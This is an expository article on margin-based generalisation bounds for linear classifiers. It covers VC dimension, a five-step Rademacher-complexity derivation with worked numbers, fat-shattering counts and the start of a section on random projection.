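# Margin bounds for linear classifiers: why a large margin and a small norm can guarantee generalisation in any dimension

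## Linear classifiers, margins and the problem of many dimensions

Margin bounds are theorems in statistical learning theory about linear classifiers, which divide the input space with a flat boundary and label one side +1 and the other −1. They limit how often such a classifier can err on new examples, given how far the training examples lie from the boundary. They are interesting because the number of input dimensions does not appear in them. Theorists first wanted such results to justify the support vector machine, a 1990s method that worked well in spaces with far more dimensions than there were training examples. Later the same results became a possible explanation for why much larger models, including neural networks, do well on data outside their training set.

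A linear classifier has a weight vector w with d coordinates. It predicts the label of an input x from the sign of the inner product ⟨w, x⟩, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. A value of exactly zero counts as a mistake. The boundary passes through the origin. Many classifiers in practice also have an offset b and use the sign of ⟨w, x⟩ + b. Appending a constant coordinate 1 to every input and b to the weights removes the need for a separate offset, but it adds one dimension and makes the vectors somewhat longer.

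The training data are n pairs of an input and a label, drawn independently from one unknown distribution. Training error is the fraction of these pairs that the classifier mislabels. Test error is the probability that it mislabels a new pair from the same distribution. A learner can compute the training error but has to estimate the test error, and a generalisation bound limits the gap between them. If some w labels every training example correctly, the data are separable and a learner can reach zero training error. That result is weaker evidence of a low test error if linear classifiers could have fitted almost any labelling of the same inputs.

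### VC dimension and the bound that runs out

If we fix a classifier before seeing the data, its training error is an average of n independent outcomes and is usually within about 1/√n of its test error. But a learner chooses w after seeing the data, from infinitely many candidates, and may well choose one whose training error is low only by chance. The classical solution is uniform convergence, which bounds the gap between training and test error for every classifier in a class at once, including the one the learner chooses. The bound is weaker for richer classes.

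Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis measured the richness of a class of classifiers by its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the class shatters. A class shatters a set of k points if, for each of the 2^k ways to label them, some member of the class produces that labelling. In *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*, Burges (1998) gives the example of straight lines in the plane, which need not pass through the origin. They can shatter some sets of three points but no set of four, so their VC dimension is 3.

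Linear classifiers through the origin in d dimensions have VC dimension exactly d. They can produce every labelling of the d points that have one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest 0, because each coordinate of w can be set to the label wanted for the corresponding point. No set of d + 1 points allows every labelling. Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions satisfy some relation a₁x₁ + … + a₍d+1₎x₍d+1₎ = 0 with coefficients that are not all zero. If some w gave the label +1 to every point with a positive coefficient and −1 to every point with a negative one, the sum of the inner products w·xᵢ, weighted by the coefficients aᵢ, would be strictly positive. The relation makes that sum zero, so no w can produce this labelling.

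The resulting bound, as Sutherland (2023), in *Margins and SVMs*, states it, is that with probability at least 1 − δ no linear classifier has a test error that exceeds its training error by more than

√( (2d/n) · (ln(n/d) + 1) ) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

Apart from the logarithm, this is of order √(d/n). At d = n the first term is √2, about 1.41, so the bound is vacuous, because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The first term drops below 1 only when there are more than five examples per dimension. Burges uses a version with other constants and finds that, with 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the corresponding term exceeds 1 once the VC dimension is above 37% of the sample size, or about 3,700.

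Better mathematics can't fix this without some assumption about the data. When d ≥ n and the inputs are linearly independent, every possible labelling of the sample, even a random one, has some w that fits it, so zero training error is no evidence that the classifier will generalise. A model is overparameterised when it has at least as many adjustable parameters as training examples, which for a linear classifier means d ≥ n. *Margin Theory*, a set of lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science (IISc), also restates a matching lower bound: for any learning algorithm, there is some distribution on which the error is of order d/n with non-zero probability.

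A classifier can still perform well when its bound is vacuous. Burges's example is the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each new point the label of the closest training point. The rule has infinite VC dimension, always fits its training data (unless identical points have opposite labels), and often performs well.

*Automatic Capacity Tuning of Very Large VC-dimension Classifiers*, by Guyon, Boser and Vapnik, gave a more pointed example. The researchers trained classifiers on 7,300 images of handwritten digits from real mail, each 16 by 16 pixels, and tested them on 2,000 more. The classifiers were polynomials in the pixel values, which are linear classifiers if each product of pixels counts as an input coordinate. At order one there are 256 parameters, and the test error was 10.5% (15.2% before the researchers removed meaningless and mislabelled images from the training set). At order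 four there are about 4 billion parameters, and the error was 4.9%, slightly better than the 5.1% of a multilayer neural network with an elaborate architecture. At order five there are about 10¹² parameters, more than a hundred million per training image, and the error was 5.2%. A bound of order √(d/n) is far above 1 at orders four and five, so it cannot explain these low errors, and something other than the parameter count must have been limiting them.

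### Margins, and why they need a norm

When parameters outnumber examples, there are usually many boundaries that separate the classes. Guyon and colleagues' algorithm picked the one farthest from the nearest training examples. Their intuition was that new examples of a class should fall in or near the region that its training examples span, so with a wide gap, those that fall slightly outside the region can still be classified correctly.

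Two quantities go by the name of margin. The functional margin of an example is y⟨w, x⟩, which is positive exactly when the prediction is right. The normalised margin divides this by the norm of w. Take three points in the plane and the weights w = (3, 4), whose Euclidean norm is 5:

| Input x | Label y | Functional margin, w = (3, 4) | Functional margin, w = (30, 40) | Normalised margin, either w |
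|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | +1 | 13 | 130 | 2.6 |
| (1, 3) | +1 | 15 | 150 | 3.0 |
| (−2, −1) | −1 | 10 | 100 | 2.0 |

Multiplying w by ten multiplies every functional margin by ten but changes no prediction, because a positive factor cannot change the sign of an inner product. The statement "this classifier has a margin of 100" is therefore empty, since rescaling w can turn any positive margin into 100. The margin describes the classifier only once the norm of w is fixed. If the Euclidean norm is fixed at 1, the margin of a point is its distance to the boundary, with a minus sign for points on the wrong side.

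The smallest normalised margin here is 2.0, but w = (2, 1) gives a larger one. Its margins are about 3.13, 2.24 and 2.24, and the smallest is exactly √5. No w can make the smallest margin larger, because every boundary passes through the origin and the third point is only √5 from the origin. This w therefore gives the maximum-margin classifier for the three points, also known as the hard-margin support vector machine.

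Boser, Guyon and Vapnik (1992), in *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers*, point out two ways to fix the scale of w. One can hold the norm of w at 1 and maximise the margin, or hold the smallest functional margin at 1 and minimise the norm. Both give the same boundary. In the example, the second method gives w = (0.4, 0.2), whose norm is 1/√5, the reciprocal of the margin. A large margin and a small norm are therefore the same property under two conventions, provided that the small-norm classifier still has functional margins of at least 1.

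The margin also depends on the scale of the inputs. Recording the same points in millimetres instead of centimetres makes every margin ten times as large, so the margin γ matters only relative to R, the largest input norm. For the maximum-margin classifier above, R²/γ² = 10/5 = 2.

Real data rarely have every point far from the decision boundary, so the theory also needs to count the exceptions. The margin loss at γ is the fraction of training examples whose normalised margin is at most γ. For w = (3, 4), the margin loss is 0 at γ = 1.9, one third at γ = 2.5 and 1 at γ = 3. Raising γ never lowers the margin loss, but it shrinks the rest of a margin bound, so choosing γ involves a trade-off.

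The norm need not be Euclidean. If the size of w is measured by the sum of the absolute values of its weights, then (3, 4) has norm 7, and the smallest margin of the three points falls from 2.0 to about 1.43, although the boundary has not moved. The inputs are then measured by the dual norm. The dual norm of x is the largest value of ⟨w, x⟩ over all w of norm 1, so ⟨w, x⟩ never exceeds the norm of w times the dual norm of x. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, while the dual of the sum of absolute values is the largest absolute coordinate. *PAC-Bayes & Margins*, a 2002 conference paper, sorts the margin bounds of its time into two families according to these two pairs of norms.

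### From Vapnik's argument to the bounds of 1999

Vapnik had studied maximum-margin boundaries since the 1960s. In 1992, Boser and colleagues showed how to find them in enormous feature spaces by writing w as a combination of training examples, without computing each of its coordinates. Their guarantee used the number of supporting patterns, the examples nearest to the boundary, rather than the size of the margin. The boundary depends only on these patterns, so removing any other example and retraining leaves it in place, and the removed example still gets its correct label. The error rate estimated by leaving out each example in turn is therefore at most the number of linearly independent supporting patterns divided by n. This count is known only after training, and a wide margin does not by itself make it small.

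Vapnik's large-margin argument bounds the VC dimension directly. If a fixed set of points lies within distance R of the origin, the classifiers that keep all of them at least γ from the boundary can shatter at most R²/γ² points, whatever the dimension d. When R/γ = 10, the limit is 100 points, even in a million dimensions.

The VC bound holds with probability 1 − δ for a class chosen in advance, and the IISc notes point out that the limit on the norm must be fixed before the sample is drawn. MLweb's *Margin-based error bound uniform in the margin* raises the same problem for margin bounds in general, since they assume γ is fixed beforehand, but a support vector machine's γ is known only after training. Someone who trains first, finds γ = 0.3 and then applies the theorem for γ = 0.3 has used the data to choose the theorem, and δ does not account for that choice.

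Vapnik's method of structural risk minimisation does not remove the dimension d from VC bounds for linear classifiers grouped by norm. The method fixes a nested list of classes beforehand, such as the classifiers with norm at most 2, 4, 8 and so on, and divides the failure probability δ among them. The University of British Columbia's *Structural Risk Minimization* notes give the k-th class the share 6/(π²k²), and since these shares add up to 1, all the bounds hold together with probability 1 − δ. But every class on the list still has VC dimension d. Sutherland explains that the VC dimension depends on the worst possible inputs, so one can take any set that linear classifiers shatter and stretch it away from the origin until small weights are enough to shatter it.

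So the hierarchy had to depend on where the sample lies, which standard structural risk minimisation did not allow. Following a 1996 conference paper, Shawe-Taylor, Bartlett and colleagues (1998) proved a version that allows this in *Structural risk minimization over data-dependent hierarchies*, and obtained a large-margin bound from it. They called the favourable property of a sample its "luckiness". The bound holds whatever the sample's margin, but is stronger when the margin is wide.

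The bounds of this period rely on a refinement of shattering called the fat-shattering dimension, which is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way with a margin of at least γ. For linear functions with weights of norm at most B and inputs of norm at most R, it is at most (BR/γ)². This form appears in *Further Results on the Margin Distribution* (Shawe-Taylor and Cristianini, 1999). Scaling up the inputs to increase the margin does not improve the bound, because it also increases R.

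Later treatments use a simpler argument to handle a margin that isn't known in advance. They prove the bound for γ = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, divide δ among these values, and round the observed margin down to the next value on the list. In the IISc version, this doubles the main term and adds √(ln log₂(2/γ)/n), which is only about 0.015 for γ = 0.001 and 10,000 examples.

In 1999 Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor published the two bounds that later work takes as its starting point. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, restate them. If every training example has normalised margin at least γ, the test error is at most a constant times

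R² ln²(n) / (γ²n) + ln(e/δ) / n.

If some examples fall short of the margin γ, the test error is at most the margin loss plus a constant times the square root of that expression. Neither formula contains d, but the bounds they give are too large to be much use. With R/γ = 10 and n = 10,000, the first comes to about 0.85 and the square root to about 0.92, before multiplying by the constant. *PAC-Bayes & Margins* reports that earlier bounds of this type had constants of 1000 or left them unstated.

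A simpler argument, using a quantity called Rademacher complexity, removes the logarithms from the square-root bound and reduces the constant to 2. For a margin γ chosen in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training data, every linear classifier has test error at most its margin loss at γ, plus 2R/(γ√n), plus a small term of order √(ln(1/δ)/n) that accounts for the chance of an unrepresentative sample. For R/γ = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the two added terms total about 0.21, whether the data have 256 dimensions or 10¹².

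This does not contradict the lower bound of order d/n. According to the IISc notes, the margin loss is large even at a small γ on the distributions that force such an error, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for them. It holds for every distribution with bounded inputs, but it is useful only when the data have a wide margin. Steinwart (2001) noted that nobody had established which distributions and feature spaces provide one.

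## Deriving the margin bound step by step

The dimension-free bound from the previous section can now be written out in full. With γ and δ fixed in advance, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ that every weight vector w of Euclidean norm 1 satisfies

test error ≤ margin loss at γ + 2R/(γ√n) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The argument comes from two papers. Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2002), in *Empirical margin distributions and bounding the generalization error of combined classifiers*, proved a bound of this kind for general classes of real-valued functions, with voting methods and neural networks in mind. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, worked out the main quantity in that bound for kernel methods, which are linear classifiers in the large feature spaces that support vector machines use. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data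 Science*, give a compact textbook version with smaller constants.

### Step 1: replace the error with a ramp

The zero-one error on an example is 1 if the margin is zero or negative, and 0 otherwise. It is awkward to analyse because it jumps. A tiny change in w can carry a point across the boundary and turn an error of 0 into an error of 1. The ramp loss changes gradually instead. As a function of the margin t = y⟨w, x⟩, it is

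φ(t) = 1 if t ≤ 0,  1 − t/γ if 0 < t < γ,  0 if t ≥ γ.

On any example, the ramp loss φ is at least the zero-one error and at most the example's contribution to the margin loss, which is 1 if t ≤ γ and 0 otherwise. So the test error is at most the expected ramp loss, and the average ramp loss on the sample is at most the margin loss. The rest of the proof only has to bound the gap between the expected and the average ramp loss.

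After this step, correct predictions with small margins count as partial errors. In the earlier example with w = (3, 4), the three points have margins 2.6, 3.0 and 2.0, and the training error is zero. At γ = 2.5, the point with margin 2.0 has a ramp loss of 1 − 2.0/2.5 = 0.2, so the average ramp loss is about 0.067. The margin loss counts that point as a full error, so it is one third. Bandeira and colleagues keep the ramp loss in their final theorem, which makes the theorem slightly stronger than the version with the margin loss.

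Support vector machines train with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − t/γ), which equals the ramp loss for positive margins but keeps growing as the margin becomes more negative. The hinge loss is convex and therefore easy to minimise, whereas Sutherland notes that minimising the ramp loss plus a penalty on the norm of w is NP-hard. The proof uses the ramp loss because the next step needs a loss that never exceeds 1. The learner need not minimise the ramp loss, because the bound applies to w however it was found.

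### Step 2: from the actual gap to the expected gap

Because the learner chooses w after seeing the data, the proof considers the worst case over all w of norm at most 1:

G = max over w of ( expected ramp loss of w − average ramp loss of w on the sample ).

G depends on the sample, so it is random, but McDiarmid's inequality shows that it rarely rises far above its mean. If a function of n independent examples changes by at most c when any one example changes, the probability that it exceeds its mean by t or more is at most exp(−2t²/(nc²)).

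Ramp losses lie between 0 and 1, so replacing one training example changes the average ramp loss of every w by at most 1/n. It therefore changes G by at most 1/n. With c = 1/n the probability becomes exp(−2nt²), and setting this equal to δ gives t = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). So with probability at least 1 − δ,

G ≤ (mean of G) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

Requiring higher confidence increases the bound only slightly. With 10,000 examples, the added term is 0.012 for δ = 0.05 and 0.026 for δ = 10⁻⁶.

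McDiarmid's inequality doesn't account for how much the losses vary. If nearly every example has a ramp loss of 0, replacing one of them usually changes nothing, but the inequality still allows for a change of 1/n. This is one reason the bound doesn't improve when the sample has no margin errors. Rakhlin (2018), in *Margin Analysis for Classification*, points out that in that case the guarantee should shrink like the square of R/(γ√n), which requires a harder proof.

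G is a supremum over infinitely many w, so its probabilities need not be well defined, a problem textbooks often pass over. Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) had to deal with it in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* when they wrote a computer-checked proof of McDiarmid's inequality and of the results in steps 3 and 5. They showed that if the functions vary continuously with w, a countable set of w gives the same supremum, so its probabilities are well defined. The ramp loss meets this continuity condition, unlike the zero-one error.

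### Step 3: compare the losses with random signs

To bound the mean of G, the proof has to get rid of the expected ramp loss inside it, which depends on the unknown distribution. It does so with a ghost sample, a second set of n examples from the same distribution that exists only on paper. The expected ramp loss of w is the mean of its average ramp loss on the ghost sample. By Jensen's inequality, the maximum of a mean is never more than the mean of the maximum, so

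mean of G ≤ E max over w of (1/n) Σᵢ ( φ(t′ᵢ) − φ(tᵢ) ).

Here tᵢ is the margin of w on the i-th training example, t′ᵢ is its margin on the i-th ghost example, and E stands for the average over both samples.

The i-th training example and the i-th ghost example have the same distribution, so swapping them leaves the expectation unchanged. The swap reverses the sign of the i-th term. One can therefore toss a fair coin for each i to decide whether to swap, which amounts to multiplying the term by a random sign σᵢ that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. This is symmetrisation. Maximising separately over the ghost terms and the training terms can only increase the total, and both parts have the same mean. The result is

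mean of G ≤ 2 · E max over w of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ φ(tᵢ).

The expectation on the right is the Rademacher complexity of the ramp losses. For any class F of functions, the definition is

ℜₙ(F) = E max over f in F of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ f(zᵢ),

where the zᵢ are the examples. It measures how well the best function in the class can match n random signs. A class with a single function has complexity 0, because its correlation with the signs averages out to zero. A class that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 on the sample has complexity 1, since it always contains a perfect match. The predictions of linear classifiers have complexity 1 when the inputs are linearly independent, which requires d ≥ n. So for them a bound based on matching signs fails in the same way as the VC bound.

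Bandeira and colleagues motivate the definition by imagining a random split of the sample into a training half and a test half. The difference between a classifier's error rates on the two halves is 2/n times the sum of its errors, with a plus sign for examples in one half and a minus sign for those in the other. If, for a typical split, this difference is large for some classifier in the class, then a low error on one half is poor evidence of a low error on the other.

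Papers define Rademacher complexity slightly differently, which matters when comparing constants. Koltchinskii and Panchenko take the absolute value of the sum, and Bartlett and Mendelson also multiply it by 2.

Symmetrisation probably loses no more than a constant factor. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *On the Rademacher Complexity of Linear Hypothesis Sets*, quote a two-sided result for classes with values between −1 and 1 that contain the negative of each of their functions. The expected worst gap in either direction for such a class lies between (ℜₙ − 1/√n)/2 and 2ℜₙ. Ramp losses are never negative, so the result doesn't apply to them directly, but it suggests that avoiding symmetrisation would improve the bound by at most a factor of about four. Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari, in *On the Complexity of Linear Prediction*, found their bounds a factor of 2 worse than the guarantees for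 online algorithms, which learn from one example at a time. They attribute this difference mainly to symmetrisation.

### Step 4: remove the ramp

Nothing so far has used the fact that the classifiers are linear. The contraction lemma, which goes back to Ledoux and Talagrand, removes φ and leaves the linear functions behind. If φ never changes by more than L times the change in its argument, then

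E max over w of Σᵢ σᵢ φ(tᵢ) ≤ L · E max over w of Σᵢ σᵢ tᵢ.

The ramp falls from 1 to 0 over a distance γ, so L = 1/γ.

The proof of the lemma deals with one example at a time. Start with the last, and let U(w) be the sum of the other n − 1 terms. Half the time σₙ is +1 and the maximum is over U(w) + φ(tₙ(w)). The other half it is −1, and the maximum is over U(v) − φ(tₙ(v)), possibly at a different weight vector v. The average of the two is

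½ · max over w and v of ( U(w) + U(v) + φ(tₙ(w)) − φ(tₙ(v)) ).

The two values of φ differ by at most |tₙ(w) − tₙ(v)|/γ. Exchanging w and v leaves U(w) + U(v) unchanged, so removing the absolute value does not change the maximum. This gives the original average with φ(tₙ) replaced by tₙ/γ. Repeating the argument for the other examples proves the lemma.

We can also remove the labels. Since tᵢ = yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩, each term contains σᵢyᵢ, which is a fair random sign whatever the label is. The Rademacher complexity of the ramp losses is therefore at most 1/γ times that of the linear functions x ↦ ⟨w, x⟩.

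Contraction can make the bound loose. The ramp is flat below 0 and above γ, so small changes in w don't affect the loss of an example far from the boundary, but contraction treats that example as if the slope were 1/γ everywhere. The Rademacher complexity of the ramp losses is at most ½, because the best possible match to the random signs has a loss of 1 where the sign is +1 and 0 elsewhere, which gives ½ on average. The lemma's bound, however, grows without limit as γ shrinks. Even so, the sharper bound of Larsen and Schalburg also uses Rademacher complexity and contraction.

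Koltchinskii and Panchenko's version of the lemma keeps the absolute values, which introduces another factor of 2, so their theorem has a 4 where later ones have a 2. They also showed that, for function classes in general, no penalty that grows more slowly than 1/γ as γ shrinks is enough. Their example is an infinite list of functions, each wrong half the time, with slowly shrinking margins. Among roughly the first 2ⁿ functions, one is likely to fit all n training examples by luck, with a margin of order 1/√n. For that function, a penalty proportional to 1/(γ√n) stays roughly constant as n grows, but a penalty that grew more slowly with 1/γ would tend to zero. The bound would then imply a small test error for a function that is wrong half the time.

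### Step 5: bound the complexity of the linear functions

It remains to find how well linear functions with weights of norm at most 1 can match random signs. Let S = σ₁x₁ + … + σₙxₙ be the signed sum of the inputs. Then

(1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ = (1/n) ⟨w, S⟩.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ⟨w, S⟩ is at most ‖w‖‖S‖. The two are equal when w points in the direction of S, so the complexity is exactly E‖S‖/n. Jensen's inequality then gives E‖S‖ ≤ √(E‖S‖²).

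Expanding ‖S‖² produces a term σᵢσⱼ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩ for every pair i and j. When i and j differ, the signs are independent and the term averages to zero. When they are equal, σᵢ² = 1 and the term is ‖xᵢ‖². So

E‖S‖² = ‖x₁‖² + … + ‖xₙ‖² ≤ nR²,

and the complexity is at most √(nR²)/n = R/√n. The number of dimensions never enters, because only the lengths of the inputs matter. The Euclidean norm does matter, since other norms need a different estimate for S.

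The Cauchy–Schwarz step is exact, and Awasthi and colleagues proved that Jensen's inequality overestimates the average length of S by a factor of at most √2. Two copies of the same unit vector attain this factor. Their signed sum has length 2 half the time and 0 the other half, so its average length is 1 and its root mean square length is √2. For orthogonal inputs, Jensen's inequality is exact because S has the same length for every choice of signs. Using R for every input can loosen the bound more if a few inputs are much longer than the rest. Sutherland's version avoids this by bounding the mean squared length instead of the maximum.

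Together, the steps imply that the mean of G is at most 2 · (1/γ) · (R/√n). Adding the confidence term from step 2 and the margin loss from step 1 gives the margin bound.

### What the bound gives in numbers

With R = 1 and δ = 0.05, the two terms that come on top of the margin loss are:

| Examples n | Margin γ | 2R/(γ√n) | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.200 | 0.012 | 0.212 |
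| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.063 | 0.004 | 0.067 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 2.000 | 0.012 | 2.012 (vacuous) |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.201 |

If every training margin is above 0.1, using ten times as many examples lowers the upper bound on test error from about 21% to about 7%. If the margin is ten times smaller, it takes a hundred times as many examples to keep the main term of the bound the same.

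Constants matter at these sample sizes. In place of the two terms in the table, Bartlett and Mendelson's theorem for kernel classifiers has a main term of up to 4R/(γ√n) and a confidence term of (8/γ + 1)√(ln(4/δ)/(2n)). For γ = 0.1 and n = 10,000 these are 0.4 and about 1.2, so their theorem is vacuous where the later version gives 0.21. The confidence term is large because they estimate the complexity of the linear functions from the sample, then multiply the uncertainty in that estimate by a factor proportional to 1/γ. Bandeira and colleagues also measure complexity on the sample, but for the ramp losses, before contraction. Their confidence term is 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), about 0.04, and doesn't depend on γ.

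### Choosing γ when some margins are small

The bound should tolerate exceptions because a single example with a small margin can otherwise make it much larger. Suppose 9,999 training examples have margins above 0.1 and one has a margin of 0.001. Keeping the margin loss at zero would require γ below 0.001, which would make the main term more than 20. Setting γ = 0.1 and counting that example as an error adds only 0.0001 to the bound.

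Usually the margins are more spread out, so the number of exceptions grows gradually as γ increases. The next table uses an invented but plausible spread of margins, again with R = 1 and δ = 0.05. The last two columns give the full bound, including the margin loss.

| γ | Margin loss at γ | Bound, n = 10,000 | Bound, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.022 (vacuous) | 0.111 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.432 | 0.061 |
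| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.262 | 0.071 |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.232 | 0.131 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.379 | 0.308 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.662 | 0.606 |

With 10,000 examples, the best choice is γ = 0.2, even though 12% of the sample then counts as errors when at most 1% can be misclassified. With a million examples, the main term is ten times smaller and the best choice is γ = 0.05.

Support vector machines for data that aren't separable make a similar compromise during training, by minimising the hinge loss plus a penalty on the norm of w. IISc's *Margin based generalization bounds* gives a bound of the same form. It fixes the functional margin at 1 and replaces the ramp loss with the larger hinge loss, so the bound is the average hinge loss plus a term proportional to the limit on the norm of w and the usual confidence term.

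### Making the bound hold for every γ

The theorem requires γ to be chosen before seeing the data, and picking the best row of the table afterwards breaks this requirement. If the analyst listed these six values in advance, applying the theorem to each with failure probability δ/6 makes all six bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. At n = 10,000, this raises the confidence term only from 0.012 to 0.015.

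To cover every margin, Koltchinskii and Panchenko used the halving list mentioned earlier. Let γₖ = R/2ᵏ for k = 1, 2, 3, …, and apply the theorem at γₖ with failure probability δ/(2k²). The sum of 1/k² over all k is π²/6, which is less than 2, so the failure probabilities add up to less than δ. The confidence term at γₖ is √(ln(2k²/δ)/(2n)), which is at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) + √(ln k/n).

Any γ between 0 and R lies just above some grid point, with γₖ < γ ≤ 2γₖ. The margin loss at γₖ is no larger than at γ. Also, 1/γₖ is at most 2/γ, and k is at most log₂(2R/γ). So with probability at least 1 − δ, every w of norm 1 and every γ in this range satisfy

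test error ≤ margin loss at γ + 4R/(γ√n) + √( ln log₂(2R/γ) / n ) + √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

The grid can stop at R because no margin can exceed R, so the margin loss at any larger γ is 1. Sutherland instead fixes the functional margin at 1 and builds the grid over norms, doubling the norm limit each time. The smallest norm must then be chosen without looking at the data. Sutherland notes that a theorem in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook omits this condition and is wrong as stated.

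For γ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the total rises from 0.212 to 0.426, almost entirely because the main term doubles. Using the theorem directly at 1/16, the nearest grid point below 0.1, gives 0.338, and a finer grid avoids most of the increase. Koltchinskii and Panchenko remark that such a grid can bring the extra factor of 2 as close to 1 as one likes. If each grid point is the previous one divided by 1.1 instead of 2, the nearest point below 0.1 is about 0.092, the 25th on the list, and the total is 0.239.

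## Why the number of dimensions drops out

Steps 1 to 4 of the derivation work for any class of functions, so the number of dimensions could have entered only at step 5, the estimate of how well linear functions can match random signs. That estimate depends on the inputs only through their lengths. Two other arguments reach the same conclusion without Rademacher complexity. One is based on counting how many points can take every possible labelling with a wide margin, and the other on projecting the data at random into fewer dimensions and checking that the margin survives. In each case, R²/γ² replaces the d in a VC bound.

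### Random signs make the inputs cancel

The sum of 10,000 inputs of length 1 has length 10,000 if they all point the same way. If each input is first given a random sign, the sum S is the end point of a random walk with 10,000 steps, and most of the steps cancel out. The mean squared length of S is 10,000, so S is typically about 100 long.

Two inputs show why their directions don't matter. If x₁ and x₂ have length 1 and inner product c, then x₁ + x₂ has squared length 2 + 2c and x₁ − x₂ has squared length 2 − 2c. Random signs produce the two cases equally often, so the average is 2 for any c. The number of dimensions, d, restricts which inner products are possible. For example, 10,000 inputs can all be at right angles in 10,000 dimensions, but in the plane some must point in nearly the same direction. With any number of inputs, though, the inner products cancel in the average, so the average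 doesn't depend on d.

The dimension d still has a small effect, because the complexity depends on the average length of S rather than its root-mean-square length. The average length is about 0.80√n for large n if all the inputs lie on one line, and exactly √n if they are orthogonal. Going from one dimension to 10,000 can therefore raise the complexity of the linear functions by about 25%, while their VC dimension goes from 1 to 10,000.

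The calculation also gives a kind of significance test for margins. If we treat the random signs as labels, no w of norm 1 has an average margin above ‖S‖/n, which is about 0.01 here, and the smallest margin cannot exceed the average. A margin of 0.1 on 10,000 real labels is therefore about ten times what the best classifier can typically reach on random labels, in any number of dimensions.

### How many points can take every labelling

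A limit on the norm of w leaves the VC dimension at d but restricts how large the margins can be. *Week 7*, a set of lecture slides from the University of California San Diego (Wang, 2026), shows this for the d points that have one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest 0. The vector w = (y₁, …, y_d)/√d has norm 1 and gives these points any chosen labels y₁, …, y_d, but with a margin of only 1/√d.

The fat-shattering dimension counts only labellings with a margin of at least γ. The full definition, on MLweb's *Fat-shattering dimension* page, also allows each point its own threshold, which is the same for all labellings, and measures the margin from that threshold instead of from zero.

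For linear functions with weights of norm at most 1, we can set all the thresholds to zero. Let w₊ be the weight vector for some labelling and w₋ the one for the reversed labelling. The thresholds cancel in ½(w₊ − w₋), which has norm at most 1 and a margin of at least γ on every point.

Now suppose that k points of length at most R can take every labelling with margin γ. For each labelling y there is then a w of norm at most 1 with yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ ≥ γ for all i. Adding the k inequalities gives

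⟨w, y₁x₁ + … + yₖxₖ⟩ ≥ kγ,

so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the signed sum y₁x₁ + … + yₖxₖ has length at least kγ. Since this holds for every labelling, the average of its squared length over all 2^k labellings is at least k²γ². But averaging over all labellings is the same as averaging over random signs, and the cancellation argument puts that average at ‖x₁‖² + … + ‖xₖ‖², which is at most kR². Therefore k²γ² ≤ kR², or

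k ≤ R²/γ².

Orthogonal points of length R attain this limit. For any labels, the vector w = (y₁x₁ + … + yₖxₖ)/(R√k) has norm 1 and margin R/√k on every point, which equals γ when k = R²/γ². With R = 1 and γ = 0.1, a set of 100 orthogonal points can be separated with margin γ under every labelling, provided that d is at least 100, and no set of 101 points can.

Well above the limit, almost no labelling has a wide margin. For a labelling to have margin 0.1 on 10,000 inputs of length 1, its signed sum must be at least 1,000 long, ten times the typical length. Flipping one sign changes the length by at most 2, so by McDiarmid's inequality fewer than one in 10¹⁷ labellings have a sum that long.

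An offset in the classifier complicates the proof but barely changes the result. Vapnik's theorem for boundaries with an offset sets the limit at R²/γ² rounded up, plus one (or d + 1 if that is smaller). Vapnik assumed in his proof that the worst case is a regular simplex, with all points equally far apart, and Burges pointed out that nobody had proved this. *On the VC Dimension of Bounded Margin Classifiers* (Hush and Scovel, 2001) supplied the missing proof. One of its two arguments averages only over labellings that split the points as evenly as possible, so that the offset cancels. Rounding up is necessary because the three corners of an equilateral triangle in a circle of radius 1 can take every labelling with margin 0.75. R²/γ² is then about 1.78, and rounding down would give a limit of only two points. Appending a constant coordinate to the inputs, the usual way to remove an offset,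 gives a much weaker limit, according to *Fat-Shattering Dimension of $k$-fold Aggregations* (2021).

The error bound derived from this count is very loose. MLweb's *Margin-based error bound with the fat-shattering dimension* replaces the VC dimension with the fat-shattering dimension at width γ/16 and multiplies it by two logarithmic factors. For R/γ = 10, the dimension at that width can be as high as 25,600, and the term added to the margin loss falls below 1 only with about 100 million examples. The corresponding term in the Rademacher bound is 0.21 with 10,000 examples.

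### Random projection

A wide margin also makes most of the dimensions unnecessary. A random matrix A with k rows and d columns, whose entries are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1/k, maps each input x to Ax, which has only k coordinates. Johnson and Lindenstrauss proved in 1984 that random projections of this sort nearly preserve lengths, and the required k does not depend on d.

The number of dimensions drops out because each coordinate of Ax is Gaussian with variance ‖x‖²/k, however many coordinates x has. The squared length of Ax is the sum of the squares of these k independent coordinates, so its mean is ‖x‖² and its relative error is of order 1/√k. Vempala's *Lecture 5* shows that the squared length is off by more than a fraction ε with probability at most 2·exp(−(ε² − ε³)k/4).

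Margins are inner products, so lengths alone are not enough. Kakade, in *Dimensionality Reduction and Learning*, gets from one to the other with the identity

4⟨u, v⟩ = ‖u + v‖² − ‖u − v‖².

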